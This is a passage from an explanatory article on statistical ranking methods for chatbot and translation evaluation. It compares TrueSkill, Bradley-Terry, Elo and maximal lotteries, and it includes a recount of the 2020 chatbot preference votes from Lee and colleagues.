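Sakaguchi and colleagues also used TrueSkill to choose which systems to compare. On Xbox Live, a formula matches players who are likely to draw, because close games are more fun and more informative. But with such a large β, the formula rated nearly every pair as an even match, so they replaced it with a simpler weight, e^−|μa − μb|. The procedure takes one system, such as the one with the largest σ, then picks its opponent at random using these weights. An opponent whose μ is one point away is 37% as likely to be picked as one with the same μ.

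This way of choosing comparisons was tested on existing votes from the 2013 contest. Among the 13 French–English systems, the first fifth of the comparisons covered all pairs fairly evenly. In the last fifth, most were between systems close together in the ranking.

To measure the uncertainty in the ranks, they ran the procedure 100 times. For each system, they discarded the two highest and two lowest ranks and took the range of the rest. They put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster, which means there was not enough evidence in the votes to rank one above another. Running the procedure 1,000 times gave the same clusters. The instructions that Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme published with their code, *TrueSkill for WMT*, recommend at least 100 runs and include a script that suggests which systems to compare next.

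The accuracy test compared TrueSkill with two other methods, using votes for ten language pairs. Each method learned from between 400 and 6,400 votes, then predicted whether each of 2,000 other votes would be a win, a loss or a tie. Expected Wins, the contest's own score, averages a system's win rates against each opponent and ignores ties. A model by Hopkins and May makes assumptions about noise similar to TrueSkill's but fits all the votes together by repeated random sampling.

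| Votes used for training | Expected Wins | Hopkins and May | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.5% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| 1,600 | 47.9% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| 6,400 | 48.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% |

Even a method that knew the most common result for every pair would have reached only 52.5%, so these figures are better than they look. The training votes came from both researchers and paid crowdworkers. When the methods learned from researchers' votes alone, TrueSkill's lead over the Hopkins and May model was 2.1 percentage points with 400 votes and only 0.1 with 6,400.

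Some of TrueSkill's lead may have come from better training pairs rather than from the model itself, because TrueSkill selected its own comparisons while its rivals received a random selection. When Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the probabilities that TrueSkill and the Hopkins and May model gave to the actual results, the Hopkins and May model did better on researchers' votes. The test did not include Bradley-Terry.

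The clustering results were more encouraging for a contest with a limited budget, because TrueSkill separated the French–English systems into clusters with fewer votes than either rival method. It produced the same ranking from 1,000 comparisons as from 25,000, whereas the official evaluation had used 80,000.

The contest's judges ranked five translations at a time, and the organisers split each ranking into ten pairs. TrueSkill can instead treat the five as a single contest. It applies the rule for a win or a tie to each pair of neighbours in the finishing order and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. In tests by Sakaguchi and colleagues, 400 five-way contests gave an accuracy of 49.2%, against 47.9% for 400 pairwise contests. But each five-way contest contains ten comparisons, and when the total number of comparisons was held at 400, the accuracy of five-way contests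 fell to 45.9%. Ranking several systems at once therefore helps if it saves the judges time, but ten comparisons from one ranking improve accuracy less than ten separate votes.

### Spot the Bot and FFAEval

Dialogue researchers have also used TrueSkill with judgements other than plain preference votes. In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) had chatbots talk to each other and asked crowdworkers to label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. A chatbot labelled human beat one labelled unsure or bot, and unsure beat bot. The ranking therefore measured how well each chatbot could pass for a person.

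The researchers collected 45 conversations for every pair of chatbots, cut each one to three lengths, and had two crowdworkers judge each version, giving 270 judgements per pair. They turned these into win rates, leaving out judgements with no winner, and used TrueSkill to rank the chatbots from the win rates. They then used bootstrap sampling, refitting the ranking to random resamples of the data, to group the chatbots into clusters. They repeated the experiment with three kinds of conversation, and a deliberately undertrained chatbot came last in all three, as they expected.

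Because the schedule was balanced, counting wins would probably have given much the same ranking, so this experiment was not a demanding test of TrueSkill.

*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made fuller use of TrueSkill's ability to rank more than two competitors at once. In its test, a person chats with several systems at once and picks the best reply at each turn. The chosen system gets a point, and its reply becomes part of the conversation that all the systems continue. When the person stops, the systems are ordered by points, and TrueSkill treats that order as the result of one contest. The researchers kept the Xbox starting values and ranked systems by μ − 3σ.

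Ma and colleagues tested five English and five Chinese systems, with 20 students as annotators, and compared the results with marks that a separate group gave the same systems. The TrueSkill rankings matched the order of the marks exactly in both languages, and the correlation between scores and marks was 0.98 for English and 0.99 for Chinese. A test in the style of Chatbot Arena, with two systems at a time and Elo scores, had correlations of 0.55 for English and 0.84 for Chinese. It also took annotators longer, about 665 minutes for 2,000 English replies compared with 250 for the TrueSkill method. Ma and colleagues also found that the TrueSkill scores were less sensitive to the order of the contests.

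Five systems make only ten pairs, though, and the Arena-style rankings put just two pairs in the wrong order for English and one for Chinese. The two tests also differed in much more than the rating method. When Ma and colleagues kept TrueSkill but let each Chinese system continue its own conversation, the correlation with the marks fell to 0.88 and two pairs were in the wrong order, one more than in the Arena-style test. Much of the method's success therefore seems to have come from the shared conversation.

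## What happened when both models were fitted to the same chatbot votes?

In 2020, Lee and colleagues fitted TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry to the same votes on chatbots. The two rankings had the same top three but differed on fourth place. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the study is still useful because it includes the share of wins, losses and ties for every pair, so anyone can check which ranking the votes support.

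### Ten chatbots and five sets of prompts

The two chatbots expected to do best were Blender, from Facebook's ParlAI project, and DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on Reddit discussions. As far as Lee and colleagues knew, nobody had compared the two before. The other eight chatbots were older or simpler. One, called Transformer in the study after its type of network, was trained on about 90,000 lines of everyday dialogue. Replies written by people served as baselines.

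There were five sets of prompts, and not every chatbot took part in each.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Systems, with human baselines | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCME | 200 handwritten questions and remarks | 10 | 44 |
| DBDC | 200 lines from people's chats with chatbots | 6 | 15 |
| Twitter | 200 lines from Twitter threads | 6 | 15 |
| Cornell | 1,000 lines of film dialogue | 5 | 10 |
| ESL | 200 three-turn extracts from dialogues for learners of English | 7 | 21 |

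The voters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and they earned one cent a vote. Usually three workers judged each prompt for each pair of chatbots, so a set of 200 prompts gave about 600 votes per pair. The whole study cost about $1,300.

The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several judges. It is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Lee and colleagues found values between 0.1 and 0.5, which they called "seemingly unacceptably low". They argued that they could still rank the systems because a test of statistical significance doesn't require the judges to agree. They were right about the test. If 55% of voters prefer one chatbot, enough votes will reveal that preference, even though any two voters will often disagree.

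Lee and colleagues concentrated on the NCME and ESL sets. Many of the Twitter and Cornell prompts did little to distinguish good chatbots from bad ones, because votes on them had little relation to votes on the rest of the set.

### The two rankings

On the NCME prompts, TrueSkill ranked Blender fourth, while Bradley-Terry ranked it fifth, below Transformer. Lee and colleagues described the results on the other prompt sets as similar.

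They also ranked the systems by how many opponents each one beat, which put Blender first, ahead of both human baselines, and DialoGPT fourth. Blender therefore ranged from first to fifth on the same set of prompts, depending on the method.

Bradley-Terry gave smaller standard errors than TrueSkill. Lee and colleagues thought this was probably because Bradley-Terry is "parametric", meaning it assumes a formula with a fixed set of unknown numbers. TrueSkill is also parametric, so this alone can't explain the difference.

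Transformer ranked above Blender, which is surprising given their replies. In one NCME prompt, the speaker asked for help with understanding morality. Blender asked what kind of help the speaker needed and said it was a psychologist. Transformer replied about buying a new bedroom set.

### Blender's narrow wins

Blender won more votes than it lost against eight of its nine opponents, but most of the margins were small. The table below shows the percentage of votes that Blender and Transformer won and lost against each opponent; the rest were ties. The points follow the half-win rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each side, so each pair shares 100 points.

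| Opponent | Blender won–lost | Blender's points | Transformer won–lost | Transformer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 40–30 | 55 | 21–63 | 29 |
| DialoGPT | 40–36 | 52 | 29–55 | 37 |
| Human 2 | 36–34 | 51 | 29–35 | 47 |
| OpenNMT (OS) | 33–30 | 51.5 | 38–41 | 48.5 |
| CakeChat | 32–28 | 52 | 37–36 | 50.5 |
| Controllable | 39–36 | 51.5 | 40–35 | 52.5 |
| OpenNMT (Twitter) | 39–32 | 53.5 | 41–31 | 55 |
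| ConvAI2 | 35–37 | 49 | 45–27 | 59 |
| Each other | 39–35 | 52 | 35–39 | 48 |
| Total | | 467.5 | | 426.5 |

Only two of Blender's eight wins, against human 1 and OpenNMT (Twitter), were statistically significant at the 5% level in Lee and colleagues' tests. Blender led human 2 by two percentage points, or about 12 votes out of 600. If seven people who chose Blender had chosen human 2 instead, human 2 would have beaten all eight of its opponents and ranked first by number of opponents beaten.

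DialoGPT beat only six opponents, but by wide margins. It won 70–14 against OpenNMT (Twitter) and 72–19 against ConvAI2, and its three defeats were all by five points or less. TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry both take these margins into account, which helps explain why they ranked DialoGPT above Blender.

### A recount of the published votes

The recount below does not appear in the study. It uses the study's rounded percentages and assumes every pair received the same number of votes. The last column comes from a new Bradley-Terry fit under the half-win rule, with the strengths summing to zero.

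| System | Share of points | Opponents beaten | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 67.4% | 7 of 8 | 0.64 |
| DialoGPT | 61.1% | 6 of 9 | 0.41 |
| Human 2 | 53.9% | 7 of 8 | 0.07 |
| Blender | 51.9% | 8 of 9 | 0.07 |
| OpenNMT (OS) | 48.4% | 5 of 9 | −0.06 |
| Transformer | 47.4% | 4 of 9 | −0.10 |
| CakeChat | 46.8% | 3 of 9 | −0.12 |
| Controllable | 43.0% | 2 of 9 | −0.26 |
| OpenNMT (Twitter) | 41.8% | 1 of 9 | −0.30 |
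| ConvAI2 | 40.6% | 1 of 9 | −0.35 |

Blender comes out above Transformer, contrary to the study's Bradley-Terry ranking. With equal votes per pair, any correct Bradley-Terry fit must rank the two by total points, because they met each other and the same eight other opponents. Blender has 41 more points. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because it can shift each system's points by at most half a point per opponent, which changes the gap by at most 9 points.

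Blender also stays ahead of Transformer when ties are left out. The total-points argument no longer applies, because pairs with more ties have fewer votes left, but a fit to the remaining votes puts Blender about 0.22 above Transformer in strength, compared with 0.17 under the half-win rule. The published percentages therefore do not reproduce the disagreement that Lee and colleagues reported. Transformer comes sixth in the recount, while the study's Bradley-Terry ranking placed it in the top four.

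Blender's entire 41-point lead over Transformer comes from its results against the two strongest systems, human 1 and DialoGPT. Blender scored 26 more points than Transformer against human 1 and 15 more against DialoGPT. Against all other opponents, including each other, the two chatbots each scored 360.5 points out of 700. Bradley-Terry would therefore rate them as equals if the votes involving human 1 and DialoGPT were excluded.

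Human 2 and Blender have the same strength to two decimal places, although human 2 has a higher share of the points. The two human baselines were never compared with each other, so human 2 didn't face the strongest system in the test, whereas Blender faced it and won. Bradley-Terry takes this into account, and the adjustment almost exactly cancels human 2's better results against the other systems.

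TrueSkill ranked Blender fourth because its settings made the final order almost the same as the order of wins minus losses. Lee and colleagues followed the version that Sakaguchi and colleagues had adapted for translation contests. With 600 votes for each of 44 pairs, its formula for the performance noise gives a β of 165, or 330 times the starting uncertainty. At that setting, a win raises a system's mean skill by about 0.0009 and a loss lowers it by the same amount, whoever the opponent is, and ties have almost no effect. Added up over all opponents, wins minus losses come to +63 percentage points for human 2, +35 for Blender and −47 for Transformer.

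So if the two models differ on these votes, Blender should do better under Bradley-Terry, which puts it level with human 2 instead of behind, but Lee and colleagues reported the opposite.

### Possible reasons for the mismatch

One possibility is that the Bradley-Terry fit used the majority verdict on each prompt instead of individual votes. This can reverse a narrow result. If Blender wins all three votes on one prompt but only one of three on each of two others, it has won five of the nine votes but lost two of the three prompts. However, majority verdicts tend to exaggerate one-sided results, which would make Transformer's heavy defeats by human 1 and DialoGPT count even more against it.

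The pairs may also have received different numbers of votes. Lee and colleagues write that they "occasionally" used more than three workers, and their spending also suggests this. *ChatEval* (Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues, 2019), which describes the voting platform, puts the cost of 600 votes at $7.20 including fees. At that price, three votes per prompt for every pair in the study's tables would have cost about $1,066, less than the $1,300 spent. The extra money might have paid for more votes on some pairs or for trial runs.

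Three of the NCME pairs also have unusually few unanimous prompts. For CakeChat against ConvAI2, all the workers agreed on only 5 of the 200 prompts. Three people voting at random in the same overall proportions would be expected to agree on about 34. Human 1 against DialoGPT had 3 unanimous prompts, and human 2 against DialoGPT had 2. Extra voters would make unanimity rarer, but so would a different way of tallying the votes.

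Even so, Transformer would come out ahead only if the vote counts were very uneven. If both chatbots had no votes against human 1 and DialoGPT, they would only be level. Transformer would also need extra weight on the comparisons that favoured it, such as those with ConvAI2.

The data used to fit the models may have been prepared differently from the data in the table. The platform records a tie when two replies are identical, and it removes workers whose votes look unreliable. Either step could have been applied to only one set of data. The tables also appear to contain at least one error. On the DBDC prompts, DialoGPT beat Controllable by 51% to 35%, but the p-value listed beside this result is 0.36, which would mean that chance could easily produce such a lead. With about 600 votes, a 16-point lead is roughly four standard errors, so the p-value should be close to zero.

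It is also conceivable that the prompt sets were mixed up. Transformer does finish slightly ahead of Blender on the Twitter prompts, with 50.8% of the points against 49.8%, although rounding could explain the whole gap. The published results don't show which of these explanations, if any, is right.

### Seven suspect voters

Lee and colleagues were puzzled that Blender narrowly lost to ConvAI2. They read the replies and found 54 cases in which a worker had chosen the clearly worse reply. Seven workers made all 54 choices, and on average these workers' votes were negatively correlated with everyone else's. Lee and colleagues concluded that the result "does not hold". They acknowledged that seven such workers could turn up by chance in a study with about a thousand, but thought random guessing was more likely.

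If all 54 votes went to ConvAI2, removing them would turn Blender's defeat by about 222 votes to 210 into a win by 210 to 168, and Blender would have beaten all nine opponents. But this is a risky way to clean data, because the researchers looked for bad votes in a pair whose result surprised them, then discounted the votes they thought were wrong. A search of Blender's narrow wins might have found bad votes in its favour. A fairer method is to apply one rule to every worker, whichever system benefits. In a related study on the same platform, Sedoc and Ungar removed every worker whose votes weren't significantly correlated with other people's, which eliminated about 7% of the votes.

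Removing the 54 votes would improve Blender's score and widen its lead over Transformer, so the suspect voters can't explain why Bradley-Terry put Transformer ahead.

### Agreement no better than chance

The study's agreement figures suggest that the problem with Blender's votes extended well beyond seven people. When Blender was compared with Transformer, 39% of votes were for Blender, 35% for Transformer and 26% for a tie. If three people voted in these proportions independently of the prompt, they would all agree 0.39³ + 0.35³ + 0.26³ = 12% of the time, or on 24 of the 200 prompts. The three workers actually agreed on 18.

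The same calculation for other groups of NCME pairs gives the following totals.

| Pairs | Prompts | Unanimous prompts | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender's nine pairs | 1,800 | 218 | 212 |
| Human 2 against the six weakest chatbots | 1,200 | 152 | 152 |
| Transformer's seven pairs without Blender or human 2 | 1,400 | 350 | 217 |

In Transformer's pairings with most opponents, workers tended to agree about which reply to a given prompt was better. In pairings that included Blender or human 2, one worker's vote on a prompt was almost no help in predicting the others' votes. For Blender's nine pairs, the figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of about zero, below the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that Lee and colleagues gave for their experiments.

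This could have happened if many workers clicked at random, or if preferences depended on the person rather than the prompt. Blender's replies averaged 16 words, compared with 3 for human 1 and 8 for DialoGPT, and some people may like longer answers. A mistake in processing the votes could also have produced the pattern. The site showed the two replies in random order, so failing to match the votes back to the right systems would turn a clear preference into something close to an even split.

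Human 2's results give some reason to suspect a problem with the votes rather than the replies. In Lee and colleagues' table, human 1 beat OpenNMT (Twitter) by 74–14, while human 2 beat it by only 45–31. But when Sedoc and Ungar used the same prompts to compare both human baselines with a chatbot of this type trained on Twitter, human 2 won by more than human 1 did. They also compared the two baselines directly and found no significant difference, though the estimate slightly favoured human 2.

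Neither rating model can detect when a system's votes are mostly noise. Such a system scores about 50% against strong and weak opponents alike, so both models place it somewhere in the middle. Blender's points ranged only from 49 to 55, although its opponents ranged from the best system in the test to the worst. Its position near the middle of the NCME ranking may therefore be weak evidence of how good its replies were, and the disputed difference between fourth and fifth place is even weaker evidence.

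### Longer conversations

Blender did much better on the ESL prompts, where each reply had to follow three turns of conversation. It beat DialoGPT by 79–10, compared with 40–36 on the NCME prompts.

| Opponent on the ESL prompts | Blender won | Blender lost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| DialoGPT | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| CakeChat | 60% | 11% | 29% |
| Controllable | 56% | 16% | 28% |
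| ConvAI2 (KV-MemNN) | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| ConvAI2 (seq2seq) | 60% | 5% | 35% |

All six results were statistically significant. Workers were unanimous on 447 of the 1,200 prompts in these pairs, compared with the 322 expected by chance. Sedoc and Ungar had warned that single prompts might not be a fair test of Blender, because its developers had designed it for longer conversations. Lee and colleagues likewise concluded that Blender made better use of the conversation so far than DialoGPT.

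With margins this large, the ranking depends much less on the method. Blender ranks first whether you count beaten opponents or points. Controllable comes next, followed by DialoGPT, CakeChat and the two versions of ConvAI2.

The top place is less clear. The human baseline beat every chatbot, including Blender by 38–21, so it ranks first by number of opponents beaten. But under the half-win rule, Blender has 425 points out of 600 and the human baseline has 422.5. Every pair on this prompt set met, so with equal votes per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would rank the two by total points and also put Blender first, although the gap is small enough that rounding could reverse the order. Blender made up for losing to the human baseline by beating DialoGPT more heavily than the human baseline did.

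## Does it matter which probability curve the model assumes?

Bradley-Terry uses a logistic curve to turn the gap between two systems into a chance of winning, and TrueSkill uses a normal curve. The two curves are so similar that the choice rarely affects a chatbot ranking. Both models also assume that one number is enough to describe each system. That assumption can matter a great deal, and the 2020 chatbot votes do not fit it.

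### Two curves with nearly the same shape

*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) describes how both curves follow from Thurstone's idea of fluctuating performance. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning follows the normal curve. If they follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, the chance of winning follows the logistic curve, and the model is Bradley-Terry.

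Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, put the two models in one family. Two competitors score points at random, each at its own average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. When r is 1, the win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry, with the scoring rates as the worths. As r grows, the probability curve approaches the normal one.

Strengths and mean skills are in different units, so the fairest way to compare the curves is by their predictions for a pair with no votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, B wins 60% against C, and there are no ties. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the logistic curve the odds multiply, so the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and A should win 69.2% of the time. Under the normal curve a 60% chance corresponds to a gap of 0.253 standard deviations. Two such gaps make 0.507, which gives 69.4%.

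| A beats B, and B beats C | Logistic: A beats C | Normal: A beats C | Votes needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 735,000 |
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 16,000 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 2,500 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,500 |

The last column is the number of votes between A and C that a standard 5% significance test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It assumes that the other two win rates are known exactly. If those rates also have to be estimated from votes, the test needs about 4,400 votes for each of the three pairs in the 80% row, and about 2 million for each in the 60% row. The 60% row would then require about 6 million votes on three systems, whereas Chatbot Arena had collected a little over 3 million on all its systems by 2025.

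The curves differ most, in relative terms, in how often they predict a much weaker system will win. In the bottom row, C beats A once in 82 votes under the logistic curve and once in 193 under the normal curve. A leaderboard that mostly compares systems of similar quality will include few such pairs.

Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) examines this question for models in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths, whatever the curve. Hamilton and colleagues cite it, along with earlier work by Chambers and Cox, as evidence that the fitted logistic and normal models are usually very similar. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) chooses Bradley-Terry partly because its estimates are nearly identical to those of the normal model and its curve has a simple formula.

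Vojnović and Yun call it "folklore" that models with different probability curves predict about equally well, and cite Stern's 1992 paper as an example. But they show that the choice of curve can matter when people pick the best of more than two items. Under Bradley-Terry's extension to larger groups, showing people more items at once improves the estimated strengths only slightly. Under some other distributions of performance, the error falls much faster. The choice therefore deserves care in tests that show five answers at a time, but this result doesn't affect votes on pairs.

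### Upsets count for more under the normal curve

The two curves treat surprising votes differently. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote raises the winner's strength in proportion to one minus the winner's predicted chance of winning, so even the biggest upset counts for less than twice as much as a win between equals. Under the normal curve, the effect keeps growing as the win becomes less likely. In TrueSkill, a win that had one chance in 740 moves the ratings about four times as far as a win between equals with the same uncertainties. A few careless votes for a very weak system therefore distort the ratings more under the normal curve.

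Because of the same property, a normal-curve fit weights the gap between a system's observed and expected wins against each opponent before balancing those gaps, rather than simply matching the system's total expected wins to its total observed wins. The weight is 10% higher for a pair that splits 80–20 than for an even pair, and 36% higher for one that splits 95–5. Two systems with the same number of wins on a balanced schedule can therefore rank differently. But in Lee and colleagues' votes on the NCME prompts, no system took more than 80% of the points from another, so the weights are nearly equal and the normal curve also comes close to ranking by total points.

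### One scale cannot fit the 2020 votes

The model makes a much larger error in reproducing the votes it was fitted to. The next table compares Blender's actual share of the points against each opponent with the share that the Bradley-Terry strengths predict. It uses the recount of the NCME votes, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Opponent | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
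| Human 1 | 36% | 55% | +19 |
| DialoGPT | 42% | 52% | +10 |
| Human 2 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| OpenNMT (OS) | 53% | 51.5% | −2 |
| Transformer | 54% | 52% | −2 |
| CakeChat | 55% | 52% | −3 |
| Controllable | 58% | 51.5% | −7 |
| OpenNMT (Twitter) | 59% | 53.5% | −6 |
| ConvAI2 | 60% | 49% | −11 |

The fit has to match Blender's total score, so its errors on Blender's individual results cancel out, apart from rounding. Some of those errors are large. The model predicted that Human 1 would take 64% of the points from Blender, but voters gave it 45%. With about 600 votes, the standard error of that share is less than 2 percentage points, so chance does not plausibly explain a 19-point miss.

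Refitting the same votes with the normal curve also gives human 1 about 64%, a change of less than one percentage point. Even in the earlier table of chained predictions, the two curves differed by at most 1.3 points.

No other curve would do better. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) considers every curve that treats the two systems alike and never falls as the gap between them grows. All of these curves impose strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then A's chance of beating C must be at least as high as the higher of those two chances.

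Blender took 55% of the points from human 1, and human 1 took 80% from Controllable. Under the rule, Blender should have taken at least 80% from Controllable, but it took 51.5%. No choice of curve lets the model fit all three results. If it ranks Blender level with human 1 or higher, it must predict that Blender does at least as well as human 1 against Controllable, so its prediction for at least one of them will be off by at least 14 percentage points. If it ranks human 1 higher, it must give human 1 at least an even chance against Blender, although voters preferred Blender.

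The votes even contain a cycle: human 1 beat ConvAI2 by 70–23, ConvAI2 beat Blender by 37–35, and Blender beat human 1 by 40–30. ConvAI2's win over Blender is too close to rely on and includes the votes of the seven suspect workers, but the failure of strong transitivity doesn't depend on it.

The reason the votes fail to fit is less clear. Voters may have judged different pairs by different standards, such as preferring a longer answer when the alternative was human 1's three words. The votes on Blender may also have been mostly noise, as the poor agreement between workers suggested, but random clicking would not normally turn a Blender loss to human 1 into a 40–30 win.

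### The ranking as an average

One defence of the single ranking is that it can be useful even if the model is wrong. On a balanced schedule, Bradley-Terry ranks systems by their total wins. Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, proved that this still holds with ties, if each counts as half a win, and with a "home advantage", if the schedule balances it. For chatbots, the equivalent of home advantage would be a tendency among judges to favour the answer on the left.

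So Human 1 ranks first on the NCME prompts because it took the largest average share of the points from its opponents. This describes the votes, so it holds even if preferences are circular. It may be all that leaderboard users need if they want a system that does well against the whole field. The model goes wrong only when somebody uses the strengths to predict the result for a particular pair.

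*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the target, when preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, as the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair has equal weight and the mix of prompts is fixed. An ordinary fit gives more weight to pairs with more votes. If the model is wrong, two websites with the same voters and the same chatbots can therefore publish different rankings just because they show the pairs at different rates, and collecting more votes won't remove the difference.

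Three of the NCME systems show that a ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. Human 1 received 45% of the vote against Blender and 80% against Controllable, while Blender received 51.5% against Controllable. With equal votes per pair, human 1 ranks first. If human 1 and Blender meet more than 2.85 times as often as each of the other pairs, Blender ranks first. Chatbot Arena tends to pair close rivals, and that kind of imbalance could cause such a swap.

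Sargent and colleagues correct for the schedule by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair, which restores the equal-weight average. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of selection then counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The method requires the site to record those probabilities and give every pair some chance of selection.

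### Models that allow cycles

Other researchers prefer to drop the single scale. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, developed a method that estimates the preferences for each pair while allowing for cycles, and identifies those cycles. They report better rankings and predictions than existing methods, including for betting.

Cycles can also come from mixing people who are each consistent. If a third of voters rank three systems in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Fang and colleagues describe a mixture model for this situation, which gives each hidden group of voters its own Bradley-Terry strengths, but they warn that such mixtures are "notoriously difficult to analyze".

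*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives up the ranking. They point out that Bradley-Terry need not rank a system first even if voters prefer it to every rival, and that entering copies of one system can reorder the others. The three-system example has both defects. Blender beat both of its rivals and still ranked second. If somebody entered human 1's answers five times under different names, with equal votes for every pair and even results between the copies, Blender would move up to first because it would beat more opponents.

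Their alternative begins with the margin for each pair:

margin of i over j = (wins for i − wins for j) / (wins for i + wins for j)

A lottery gives each system a probability of being drawn. A lottery is maximal if the system drawn has, on average, a margin of zero or better against any rival. At least one maximal lottery always exists, even when systems beat each other in a cycle. If one system beats all the others, its probability is 1. Adding a copy of a system splits that system's probability between the two and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

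Applied to the ten NCME systems, this definition gives Blender 88% of the probability, ConvAI2 8% and DialoGPT 4%, a result that appears in neither study. Human 1, which ranked first under Bradley-Terry, receives none. ConvAI2 ranked last under Bradley-Terry but receives some because it narrowly beat Blender, and DialoGPT receives some because it beat ConvAI2 by a wide margin. Without the 54 suspect votes, Blender would have beaten every other system and would receive 100%.

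The lottery and the ranking differ so sharply because Bradley-Terry favours human 1 for its large wins over weak systems, while the maximal lottery favours Blender because almost nothing beats it, however narrow its own wins. The lottery's result might suit somebody who wants a system that can withstand any single rival. It is a poor guide to how much voters liked the replies in general, and it depends on narrow results that a handful of voters could reverse.

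### When groups of users disagree

Another weakness of maximal lotteries, identified by Khalaf and colleagues, is that a small change in who votes can greatly change the outcome. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both of the others and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 beats both rivals overall and receives all the probability. At 49%, models 1 and 3 receive about 49.5% each and model 2 receives the remaining 1%.

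One proposal is a "robust lottery", which maximises the worst-case win rate across all groups and possible rivals. In this example, it would draw model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Its win rate would never fall below 40% in either group. Always choosing model 1 would give a 20% win rate against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

Another experiment divided votes from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery on the combined votes gave all its probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages than in others. The robust lottery divided its probability between that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and had a much better worst-case win rate. However, somebody must decide which groups the robust lottery considers, and dividing the votes by the voter's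 profession or the subject of the prompt could produce different winners.

A lottery also does not rank the systems that receive no probability, so the developer of a mid-ranked chatbot would learn little from it. It makes poor use of indirect evidence too, because Khalaf and colleagues set the margin to zero for any pair that never met. Alder and Dogwood would therefore count as evenly matched, although Bradley-Terry separated them by odds of 12 to 1 in the first invented example. On a website with dozens of systems and many pairs with few comparisons, the single scale predicts results for those pairs. Its predictions may be wrong, but assuming a draw between the best and worst systems is usually worse.

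## What else can change the order of the systems?

The probability curve rarely reorders a chatbot ranking, but other choices can. Programs may differ in whether they process the votes in sequence, how strong a prior they start from and how cautious a score they sort by. Which pairs are compared also matters, because the ranking models don't always adjust equally for strong opponents. *Better than Average* (2021) ran Bradley-Terry, Elo and TrueSkill on results for language systems, with Elo and TrueSkill at their default settings. The three methods disagreed in places, and the paper left open which one to use.

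### The order of the votes

The order of the votes affects the result of TrueSkill's usual updates, but not of a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose Elm beats Fir, Fir beats Hazel and Hazel beats Elm. Each has one win and one loss, so Bradley-Terry rates all three equally. The table shows TrueSkill's mean skills after these votes in two orders, using the Xbox settings without ties or drift noise.

| Order of the votes | Elm | Fir | Hazel |
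|---|---|---|---|
| Elm beats Fir, Fir beats Hazel, Hazel beats Elm | 22.9 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Fir beats Hazel, Hazel beats Elm, Elm beats Fir | 25.1 | 22.9 | 25.0 |

The second row changes only the position of Elm's win, which comes last instead of first. This moves Elm from last place to first. In the first row, Elm gained 4.2 points for beating a newcomer. By the third vote, Hazel had lost to Fir and looked much weaker than Elm, so Elm dropped 6.3 points when it lost to Hazel.

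TrueSkill's estimates stop depending on the order of the votes if it goes through the votes repeatedly until the estimates settle, as Dangauthier and colleagues did with chess games. A more common remedy is to shuffle the votes, run TrueSkill many times and average the results. Elm, Fir and Hazel have equal average ratings across all six possible orders.

Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016) used this remedy in *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context*. They asked crowdworkers which of two sentences was harder to read, collected 4,200 judgements for each of two tasks, and averaged 50 TrueSkill runs. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used only 10 runs to rank the phrases radiologists use to express doubt, but it had over 34,000 comparisons, all made by language models.

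The closer two systems are, the more vote orders their ratings need to be averaged over. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two systems and calculated Elo ratings with the votes in different orders. When the better system won 60% of the votes, a single order was enough. When it won only slightly more than half, the two ratings kept crossing and became stable only when averaged over about 100 orders.

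*HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for how well language models write jokes, also measured how match order affects Elo ratings, using 10,800 matches. Across shuffled orders, the standard deviation of a model's final rating was as much as 37.5 points. A shift of that size would turn an even match into a predicted 55–45 split. Averaging the ratings over 100 random orders would cut this error to about 4 points.

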